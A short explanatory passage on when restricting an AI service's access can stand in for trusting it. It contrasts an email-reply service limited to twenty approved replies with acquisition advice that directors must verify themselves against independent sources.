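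Whether access rights can replace trust in the model depends on the design of the service as well as the job. For example, a service that answers emails could choose from twenty replies that the company has approved, with code filling in the dates and amounts. The worst outcome would be sending the wrong reply. The company would lose some flexibility, and a person would have to answer the unusual emails.

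The advice on buying a competitor can't be redesigned this way, because the directors want an argument that nobody has written in advance. They can and should deny the service access to the bank and the company's email, but this doesn't protect them from bad advice, because they would sign for the purchase themselves. They have to judge the advice as they would a consultant's, by checking its figures against sources the service did not supply and asking someone else to argue the other side.
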